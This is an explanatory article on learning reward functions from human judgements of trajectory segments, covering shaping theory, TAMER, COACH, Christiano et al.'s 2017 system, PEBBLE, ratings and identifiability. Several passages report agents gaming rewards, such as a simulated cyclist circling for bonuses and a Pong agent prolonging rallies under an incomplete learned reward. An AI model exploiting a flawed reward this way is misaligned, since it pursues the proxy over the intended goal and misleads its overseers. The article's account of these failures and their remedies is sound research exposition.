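# Learning reward from feedback on trajectory segments

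## Transitions, segments and reward shaping

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and in the standard setting a designer writes the rule that produces it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise when these tasks are done well, but few could express that as a formula over a robot's sensor readings. Instead, one can show an evaluator, usually a person, short stretches of the agent's behaviour, called segments, ask for a comparison or a score, and fit a reward function to the answers.

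### A robot in a corridor

A corridor has four cells in a row and a goal beyond the fourth. A robot starts in cell 1 and moves one cell left or right at a time. Each move between cells earns −1, and the move into the goal earns 100 and ends the episode. Klassen (2016) used the same numbers in a bicycle example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

The robot's cell is its state and each move is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so a robot that walks straight to the goal has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. Many tasks also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, the same walk has a return of about 70. From here on, the corridor has no discounting (γ = 1).

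The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from following a policy from that state onward. For the robot that always moves right, the four cells have values of 97, 98, 99 and 100. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Stepping left from cell 3 gives a reward of −1 and leaves the robot in cell 2, so its action value is −1 + 98 = 97. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Here it is 97 − 99 = −2, because the robot takes two extra steps, one left and one back, each with a reward of −1.

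A transition is one step of behaviour, consisting of a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows. A trajectory is the whole sequence of transitions in an episode, and a segment is a run of consecutive transitions cut from it. In the notation of *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), a segment of n transitions has n actions and n + 1 states, and its partial return is the sum of its rewards. Suppose the robot visits cells 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 and then the goal. That trajectory has six transitions and a return of 95. The segments 2→3→2 and 2→3→4 both have a partial return of −2, although only the second brings the robot closer to the goal.

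An evaluator who knows the true rewards could report on this trajectory at three levels of detail. Feedback on each step gives five rewards of −1 and one of 100. Feedback on segments of two transitions gives −2, −2 and 99. Feedback on the whole episode gives only the total, 95, and the learner has to work out which of the six moves kept it from being 97, a problem called credit assignment. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) treats segment feedback as the general case, because per-step feedback uses segments of one transition and trajectory feedback uses one segment covering the whole episode. With longer segments, the evaluator answers fewer questions, but each answer gives less information about any particular step. In much of the work on segments, the evaluator picks the better of two segments instead of giving numbers.

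### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds a bonus F to the task's own reward R at each transition, to help the agent learn faster than it would from R alone. In the corridor, an obvious bonus is +3 for every move to the right. A move right between cells then earns 2 and a move left still costs 1, so a robot that steps back and forth gains 1 on every round trip. With no time limit, it earns more by never reaching the goal. The same failure can occur outside toy examples. Klassen's slides quote Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

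Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to bonuses that lack a particular form. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. A bonus is potential-based if for every transition from s to s′ it equals

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the four cells have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal has potential 0. A move right between cells still gives a reward of +3, but a move left now gives −3, so going round in circles no longer gains any net reward.

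The theorem is that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the potential. The proof is short. Let Q(s,a) now stand for action values under an optimal policy. They satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the worth of an action into the next reward and the best that can follow it:

Q(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

Here E averages over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

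Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The reward inside the brackets is now R + F, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and Q(s,a) − Φ(s) is its solution. (Without discounting, the potential of the final state has to be zero.) Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. In cell 3, where the potential is −3, the value of moving right rises from 99 to 102 and the value of moving left rises from 97 to 100, so the gap is still 2. The same shift holds for any policy, optimal or not, so advantages do not change and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

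Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, only the potential-based form has this guarantee. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already established a similar result in 1975, and the idea of shaping goes back to B. F. Skinner's work with animals in the 1930s.

The theorem does not establish whether a given potential will help. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which makes the value of every state in the shaped task zero, so the agent does not need to plan ahead. But anyone who knew that function would not need to learn, so designers use rough estimates instead, such as the distance to the goal. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal benefits in learning speed over ordinary shaping, though the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their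 scale and so easier to tune.

The shaping bonuses cancel over a full episode, except for the potential of the starting state. Over a segment from the middle of an episode, they leave a remainder that depends on the segment's first and last states, which matters when an evaluator compares segments. A more basic limit is that shaping requires an existing task reward, and a task like scrambling an egg has none.

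### Praise for single actions

A person can supply the missing signal directly by watching the agent and pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. This is also called "shaping". Knox and Stone (2009) pointed out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that researchers on animal learning use the word for rewarding successive approximations to a target behaviour, where the praise is not added to another reward.

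Knox and Stone's framework, TAMER, ignores the task's reward and learns a model of the trainer instead. With each key press from the trainer, it updates its prediction of how much approval an action will earn in a given state. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval, without adding up future approval. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before praising it, so the praise directly labels recent behaviour.

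A key press does not identify which recent action the trainer is judging. In Mountain Car, a test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge one action before the next. TAMER spreads credit for each key press over a window of past time, here uniformly from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each, although the trainer can have had at most one of these actions in mind.

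Even so, the method learned quickly. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, where placing each piece takes over a second, so the delay hardly matters. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while the best competing method at that stage cleared 5. But their agents peaked far below methods that searched directly for good policies, which reached hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games.

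Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested the idea with online workers who trained a virtual dog to walk to a target without crossing forbidden cells. The dog's behaviour was scripted to be bad, mediocre or good in the first two attempts, depending on the group, and mediocre for every group in the third. The first step of the third attempt was the same for all groups, but it compared differently with the dog's earlier behaviour. On a scale from −50 to 50, average feedback on that step was +9.8 from people who had seen bad behaviour, −18.3 from those who had seen mediocre behaviour and −10.8 from those who had seen good behaviour.

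The advantage has this same property. Let the corridor robot also stand still, at a cost of 1, and suppose it moves perfectly afterwards. In cell 3, moving right is then worth 99, standing still 98 and moving left 97. For a robot in the habit of retreating, standing still has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the robot has learned to advance, the same action has an advantage of about −1. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this reading, called COACH, which uses the trainer's feedback f in place of the advantage in a standard update of the policy's parameters θ:

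Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is a step size and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely, in proportion to f.

On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, and TAMER learned three of them. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users, but one of TAMER's failures is informative regardless of the trainer. After many rapid rewards for staying still, a single further reward made the robot drive away, because TAMER treated the weaker praise as a lower rating of the action. Treating praise as ordinary reward, to be summed over time, tends to cause a different problem, in which the agent collects approval by going in circles, as in the badly shaped corridor.

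COACH still has to account for delayed feedback. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean, so the algorithm applies feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. The wheeled robot needed a delay of six steps, or 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to neural networks, used a delay of one step, just over a second, for its own task and trainers. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback equals the advantage, and proved convergence for a modified, episodic version.

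### From whole trajectories to short clips

When evaluators judge recordings, their reaction time needs no correction, and they don't have to be present while the agent learns. The first systems of this kind had evaluators judge complete runs. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour et al., 2011), a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot uses the rankings to estimate the return of new policies and choose which to try next. Swarm robotics motivated the work, because the goal there concerns the whole swarm and nobody can say what reward an individual robot should get.

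A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose demonstrations more efficiently. It describes a trajectory by the fraction of time the robot spends in each of a set of sensor-and-motor situations, and learns one weight per situation so that the better-ranked trajectory has the higher weighted sum. This sum is already close to a reward for each step, averaged over the run. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment.

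In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, published the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli objected that such demonstrations must be long enough to show how often the policy visits each situation. They instead showed the expert pairs of short snippets starting from the same state. The snippets lasted 10 steps in three of their four test problems and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle simulator with a very fine time scale. Their learner inferred a target policy directly, without a reward function, by assuming that the expert prefers the snippet that looks more like what the target policy would have done. The expert was a program with a hand-designed policy, so the experiments did not test whether people could answer such queries. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

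Starting both trajectories in the same place makes it easier to learn from the expert's preference. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) compares what different kinds of judgement require of the expert. To rank two actions she must foresee their long-run consequences, whereas with two trajectories she can see the outcomes. The algorithm must then find the steps responsible for her preference, which is harder if the trajectories start in different places. A robot that starts in cell 4 of the corridor will beat one that starts in cell 1 even if both move perfectly. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle different starts.

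Christiano and colleagues did without a common starting state that same year, because they could not reset the agent to an arbitrary state in Atari games and simulated robotics. They showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, generally from different starting states, and trained a deep neural network on the answers to predict a reward for each step. People took three to five seconds to answer an average query. The project gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's whole-trajectory experiments, with less than ten times as much human time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that short segments have since become more common than full trajectories, though it uses full trajectories itself.

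## Fitting a per-step reward to judgements of segments

Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network, called a reward model, on people's answers. It takes the agent's observation and action at one step and outputs a predicted reward. The training data contains no rewards for single steps, so the network is trained to predict rewards whose sums over segments agree with people's choices.

### The 2017 training loop

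Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximize the predicted reward. The algorithm has no access to the task's true reward.

The second process cuts pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) in the simulated robotics tasks and about 1.7 seconds (25 steps) in the Atari games. Contractors were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation.

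The third process trains the reward model on the answers collected so far. The policy then adapts to the new rewards and produces new segments to ask about. A quarter of the robotics comparisons, and 500 of those in each Atari run, came from an untrained policy at the start. The rate of queries then fell during training.

An evaluator can answer a query in four ways: left, right, tie or "can't tell". The database omits "can't tell" answers and stores each of the others as two weights, μ₁ and μ₂. These are 1 and 0 if the evaluator prefers the first segment, 0 and 1 if she prefers the second, and ½ each for a tie. The instructions for a pendulum-balancing task warned contractors to expect many ties, because the pendulum had often fallen, and many "can't tells", because it was often off the side of the screen.

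### From one answer to many steps

To turn rewards into choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. The rating of a segment is its predicted partial return R̂, the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. The probability that the evaluator prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

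P = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R̂₁ − R̂₂)))

If the predicted rewards sum to 1.0 in the first segment and 0.2 in the second, the difference is 0.8 and P is about 0.69. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the evaluator chose:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P) ]

The loss sums over all the comparisons in the database. If the evaluator picks the first segment, the derivative of that comparison's loss with respect to R̂₁ is 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, so training pushes R̂₁ up with a strength of 0.31. Because R̂₁ is a plain sum of per-step rewards, the derivative is the same for each of them. Training therefore pushes up the reward of every step in the first segment with a strength of 0.31, and pushes down the reward of every step in the second equally strongly.

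In general, the push on each step of the first segment is μ₁ − P. If the evaluator had picked the second segment, the push would have been −0.69, which is stronger because the model gave that choice a lower probability. A tie would have given 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which would have brought the two sums closer together.

So a single answer doesn't separate the good steps of a segment from the bad ones. The model can separate them when steps recur in different combinations. For example, suppose a walking robot has only three kinds of step: a stride, a wobble and a pause. The reward model stores one number for each, starting at zero. The first query compares a stride and a wobble with two pauses, and the evaluator prefers the stride and wobble. The model gave that choice a probability of P = 0.5, so the push is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the stride and the wobble both rise to 0.5, and the pause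 falls to −1 because it occurred twice.

The second query compares two strides with a stride and a wobble. Both segments' rewards now sum to 1.0, so P is again 0.5. The evaluator prefers the two strides. The stride's reward goes up twice and down once, ending at 1.0, while the wobble's drops back to 0. The model now ranks the three correctly, although nobody judged an individual step. If a wobble had followed every stride in the data, the two would have received the same updates and would still have the same reward.

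A neural network uses the same parameters to compute the reward for every step. When fitting a judgement raises or lowers the reward for one step, the rewards for similar steps move the same way, even if those steps never appeared in a query. This helps to explain how Christiano and colleagues could train agents with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience.

### Random answers, scale and the ensemble

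Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the difference between the segments grows. With a difference of 10, the evaluator should pick the worse segment about once in 22,000 queries. People misclick and misread far more often than that, and one such mistake would push every step's reward in the wrong direction with almost full strength.

Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are uniformly random. The probability becomes 0.9P + 0.05, so it never falls below 5%. In the worked example, the push drops only slightly, from 0.31 to about 0.29. For the slip at a difference of 10, it drops from almost 1 to less than 0.001, so the answer has almost no effect on the model.

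Comparisons between segments of the same length also don't determine the zero point of the reward, because adding the same constant to every step leaves the difference between their totals unchanged. The constant can still change what the agent learns. Adding 2 to every reward in the corridor would change the reward for each move from −1 to +1, and the robot would again do best by never reaching the goal, as it did with the badly chosen bonus. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation. They also hid the ends of episodes from the agent, because an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad. As a side effect, the agent could no longer gain or lose reward by changing the length of an episode.

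Finally, they trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the normalised outputs. For each model, they held out 1/e of the data, about 37%, to check for overfitting. They used the disagreement between the models to choose queries.

### What the 2017 system learned

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only for scoring. The known reward also let them use a scripted teacher, a program that always picks the segment with the higher true partial return. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human answers were half to fully as efficient as scripted ones, except on the four-legged Ant, where human answers did better, apparently because they acted as useful shaping. The human results come from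 one run per task, and one author did the labelling for two of the eight tasks.

Each of the seven Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons. With scripted answers instead, the agents came close to true-reward training in BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up in Space Invaders and Breakout. Training on human answers typically worked about as well as training on scripted ones or slightly worse, and often matched training on 40% fewer scripted ones. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained by people beat the one trained on the true reward, because people also gave credit for progress towards overtaking.

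The more useful test was on behaviours with no ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, after 900 queries and less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800 queries, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers answered these queries themselves and judged the results by eye.

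They also estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. Because the two costs were already similar, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion holds for tasks that need only a few thousand labels, but robot manipulation turned out to need many more.

### PEBBLE

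The 2017 system used policy-gradient algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience. They work well with a reward that keeps changing, but they need a lot of experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used soft actor-critic, which stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes all of them after each update. This relabelling significantly improved performance on a four-legged walking task.

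PEBBLE's other main change concerns the first queries. An untrained robot moves at random, and two clips of random movement give an evaluator little to choose between. Before asking anything, PEBBLE lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps with a reward for novelty:

r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s_k is the k-th nearest state to s among those stored so far. The reward is high where the robot has rarely been, so the robot learns varied behaviour, which makes the first comparisons more informative.

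On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, using 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher. An updated version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 answers, did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also learned six simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, but with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. People needed three to five seconds per answer in 2017, so 50,000 comparisons would take them 40 to 70 hours.

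Human trainers, again the authors, taught a Hopper to backflip with 50 queries, down from 900 in the earlier project. The comparison is only a rough guide to the improvement, because the two projects took their Hopper from different sets of benchmark tasks and neither measured the quality of the flip.

The scripted teachers in these tests never made mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with imperfect teachers, including some that give the wrong answer 10% of the time, choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, or declare ties. PEBBLE beat the updated 2017 method in most environments, but both often did badly when some answers were wrong. Ties did not cause the same harm, and on the four-legged robot, a teacher that declared close pairs tied was more useful than one that always picked a winner.

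### Scores instead of comparisons

PEBBLE still asked evaluators which of two segments was better. One could also show a single segment and ask how good it is. Christiano and colleagues decided against this mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested whether scores would be better if consistency were no problem, using a program that reported the true partial return v of each segment. The reward model then learned by regression, with the loss

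loss = (1/n) Σ (v − R̂)²

where n is the number of scored segments. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than these perfect scores. In Atari the two performed differently from game to game, and neither won consistently.

Christiano and colleagues thought the likely cause was the widely varying scale of the robotics rewards. The gradients support this explanation. Under the regression loss, the push on every step is proportional to 2(v − R̂), so a segment with a true total of 50 and a predicted total of 10 gets a push of 80 on each step. In a comparison, the push is never more than 1. A few extreme segments can therefore dominate the regression. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, which removes most of the problem.

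The simplest score is a thumbs up or down. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, model the chance of a thumbs up as a logistic function of the segment's total reward:

P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−R̂))

loss = −Σ [ y log P(up) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(up)) ]

Here y is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and Du and colleagues add a penalty on large rewards. The probability of a thumbs up follows the Bradley–Terry model with the second segment's total fixed at zero. A segment with a predicted total of 1.0 gets a thumbs up with probability 0.73, and if it does, each step's predicted reward gets an upward gradient of 0.27. Unlike comparisons, these ratings fix the zero point, because a segment with a total of zero is equally likely to get either rating. They also let an evaluator reject two bad segments, where a comparison would force her to prefer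 one or call a tie. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes binary ratings as fast and easy to give, but notes that training needs more of them.

Graded ratings, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", carry more information per answer. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, rescale the predicted totals of all rated segments to run from 0 to 1 and divide that range into one interval per rating. They set the boundaries b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on so that each interval contains as many segments as the evaluator gave that rating. The probability of rating i for a segment with rescaled total R̃ is

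Q_i = exp(−k(R̃ − b_i)(R̃ − b_{i+1})) / Σ_j exp(−k(R̃ − b_j)(R̃ − b_{j+1}))

and the loss is −log Q_i for the rating that the evaluator gave, summed over segments. The constant k controls how noisy the ratings are. The product in the exponent is negative only when R̃ lies between the two boundaries, so that rating gets the highest probability. With five equal intervals, k = 30 and a total exactly in the middle, the middle rating has a probability of 62%, its two neighbours 19% each and the two extremes about 0.5% each.

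*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that cross-entropy ignores the order of the ratings, so mistaking a 3 for a 4 is penalised as much as mistaking it for a 1. That is true of cross-entropy in general but less so here, because the probabilities come from positions on a single scale. In the example, the loss is 1.7 if the evaluator gave a neighbouring rating and 5.3 if she gave an extreme one.

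A more serious weakness is that the loss draws all segments with the same rating towards the middle of their interval, even if some are much better than others. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, proved that the evaluator's true reward function may therefore not minimise this loss. Their method, R4, takes one segment from each rating level, ranks them by predicted total reward and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three segments have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Training uses a smoothed version of the ranks, because exact ranks change in jumps and so have no useful gradient. If the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that put every higher-rated segment above every lower-rated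 one.

Whether people's time is better spent on ratings or comparisons is unsettled. White and colleagues had 20 people spend 30 minutes rating segments on a two-level scale and 30 minutes comparing them. Participants gave about 14 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found comparing more demanding. Agents trained on ratings did as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, but each task had only six or seven participants. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* found the opposite for another quick kind of feedback.

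In this 2026 work, agents trained on preferences did considerably better after 20 minutes of human time than agents trained on sparse labels, although each sparse label took less time to give than a preference.

In simulations, feedback that is richer than comparisons does well. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six locomotion tasks against White's method, PEBBLE and two of PEBBLE's successors. R4 learned faster than all of them on three tasks and ended with higher returns on four. The tests counted one rating as equal to one comparison, even though a comparison requires watching two segments. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including ratings from 1 to 10 fitted by regression, and found that other kinds matched or beat comparisons. But a program that computes ratings from the true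 reward rates consistently, and the main reason for choosing comparisons was that people find this difficult.

Kharyal and colleagues also collected ratings from eight people, who gave 100 per task. The participants chose their own number of rating levels, from 4 to 12, and often gave different ratings to segments with similar true returns. R4 still learned almost as well from these ratings as from simulated ones, and it beat White's method on both tasks. The participants gave no comparisons, so the study cannot settle whether it is better to ask for ratings or comparisons.

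### Label efficiency in 2025 and 2026

The lowest label counts now come from offline methods, which learn from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 10 comparisons per task on Meta-World, where PEBBLE had used thousands. The method trains several reward models, computes the values each implies, and selects for labelling the pair of segments on which those values disagree most. It also plans less far ahead where the value estimates are uncertain, to avoid optimizing for errors in the learned reward. Its average score over ten tasks was 65.3, against 25 to 57 for four other methods that also used 10 comparisons per task.

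These 10 comparisons are not a direct replacement for PEBBLE's thousands, because the recordings already contain a lot of information about how to act. To measure how much, Yang and colleagues trained the same offline algorithm with a reward of zero everywhere. On a task of pushing an object to a target, it scored 57.5 with zero reward and 59.1 with the learned reward. On a sweeping task, the learned reward raised the score from 29.0 to 78.5. How much the labels help depends heavily on the task and the recordings.

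Other ways of reducing the number of labels needed also use additional data. *UBP2* (2026), which still calls feedback efficiency a challenge, lists human demonstrations, reward models pretrained on similar tasks, and models of the environment learned in advance. UBP2 uses none of these and learns only from its own exploration and the evaluator's answers, so it is a stricter test of how much can be learned from those answers without additional data.

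Most of these numbers come from scripted teachers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences uses a known reward instead of people, because people cost too much. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

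When researchers have compared human answers with scripted ones, the human answers have lowered scores modestly on average, but the drop varies by dataset. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with scripted ones across seven datasets. On one walking dataset, using human answers lowered the score from 108.1 to 90.8, while on several others it barely changed the score.

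A newer way to save human time is to have another AI system answer the queries. Two of the methods tested in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to choose between two frames from a robot-arm task. Both then fit the reward to these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used for people's answers.

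## How the learned reward differs from per-step reward shaping

A reward model and a shaping bonus both supply a number at every step, and a learning algorithm uses them in the same way. But a designer adds a shaping bonus to a task reward, which still defines the task. If the bonus misleads the agent, she can see that the return on the task reward is low and change the bonus. A learned reward normally replaces the task reward, so an error in it changes the goal. The agent's score on the learned reward can then keep rising while its behaviour gets worse.

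Potential-based shaping guarantees that the optimal policy won't change, which is valuable if the task reward describes what the designer wants. When people's answers are the only source of reward, there is no task reward to preserve. Even with a task reward, a designer may not want the guarantee. *IncentRL* (2026) penalizes outcomes that differ from preferred ones, which can change the optimal policy. That is a fault if the preferences are meant only as guidance, but not if they are an extra requirement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* falls between shaping a reward and replacing it, because it starts from a faulty hand-written reward and uses comparisons to correct it.

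### Bicycle circles and endless rallies

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to learn to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Riding towards the goal earned a bonus and riding away carried no penalty, so the agent rode in circles and gained reward on each one. Before any training, a designer can find this kind of fault by adding up the bonus around a loop, and fix it by deducting as much for riding away as she adds for riding closer.

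A reward model can produce similar behaviour for a different reason. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the table-tennis game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A scripted teacher made the comparisons without mistakes, so bad judgement was not the cause. The reward model had learned from the play of an untrained agent, and it captured only part of the true reward. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover.

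The reward was the output of a neural network, so nobody could have found this fault by adding up the terms of a formula. The remedy is to keep asking evaluators to compare clips as the agent changes, so that they eventually see the endless rallies and prefer clips in which the agent scores.

### What comparisons can determine

More data would have helped in Pong. Some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same answers. Potential-based shaping is the main example. Take a segment that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and add a shaping bonus with γ = 1. Over the segment, the bonus comes to

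[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If every episode in the corridor starts in cell 1 and ends at the goal, the bonus adds the same amount to every episode's return. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two returns, so we cannot distinguish R from R + F using whole-episode comparisons, however many we collect. Segments cut from the middle of episodes usually have different endpoints from one another, so the bonus usually changes the predicted answers for them.

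Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assumed that evaluators answer according to the Bradley–Terry model with a known level of noise, and that every possible pair comes up infinitely often. They proved that comparisons of whole trajectories then determine the reward except for two things: the reward of any transition that the agent can never reach from a starting state, and potential-based shaping whose potential has the same value in every starting state.

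Neither of these affects the optimal policy in the environment where the comparisons took place. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain why in terms of returns. Each probability of choosing one trajectory over another corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so the full set of probabilities fixes all returns up to a single added constant. The optimal policy depends only on returns, so it is fixed too, although the rewards of individual steps are not. (Lang and colleagues assume here that the evaluator sees everything that matters.)

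Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of segments determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The proof relies on comparing segments of different lengths, including a single transition with an empty segment. An empty segment has a partial return of zero, so the probability of preferring the transition determines its reward. Real systems almost never use such a comparison. Skalse and colleagues left open what happens when segments have a minimum or maximum length.

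Demonstrations determine the reward less fully than segment comparisons do. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential-based shaping and changes to transitions that the expert never makes. There is further ambiguity when the reward also depends on which state an action happens to lead to. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the rewards are 4 and 0. Swapping the rewards leaves the average at 2, so the expert acts the same way. If the probabilities later change to 90% and 10%, one version of the reward averages 3.6 and the other 0.4. Segment comparisons avoid this problem because an evaluator can judge the two outcomes separately.

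These results also depend on the evaluator making mistakes. An evaluator with Bradley–Terry noise errs more often when two partial returns are close, so her error rate reveals the size of the gap as well as the order. A perfectly consistent evaluator reveals only the order. Knox and colleagues (2022) give an example with a safe action that always earns 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better choice because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be better, but a consistent evaluator would rank the outcomes the same way in both cases, with winning above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above losing.

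Under the Bradley–Terry model, the evaluator would wrongly choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11 and once in 8,000 if it is 9. It would take tens of thousands of answers to that query to learn which prize is correct, and ordinary misclicks would hide the difference. The theorems therefore give an upper limit on what comparisons can determine, and a real dataset may determine far less.

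### A preference for progress

So far, the evaluator has judged segments by the task's own rewards, but people often judge by something else as well. In a longer corridor, every move might have a reward of 0 except the move into the goal. In one segment, the robot advances from five cells away from the goal to two, and in the other it retreats from two cells away to five. Both segments have a partial return of 0, so the model predicts that an evaluator is equally likely to choose either.

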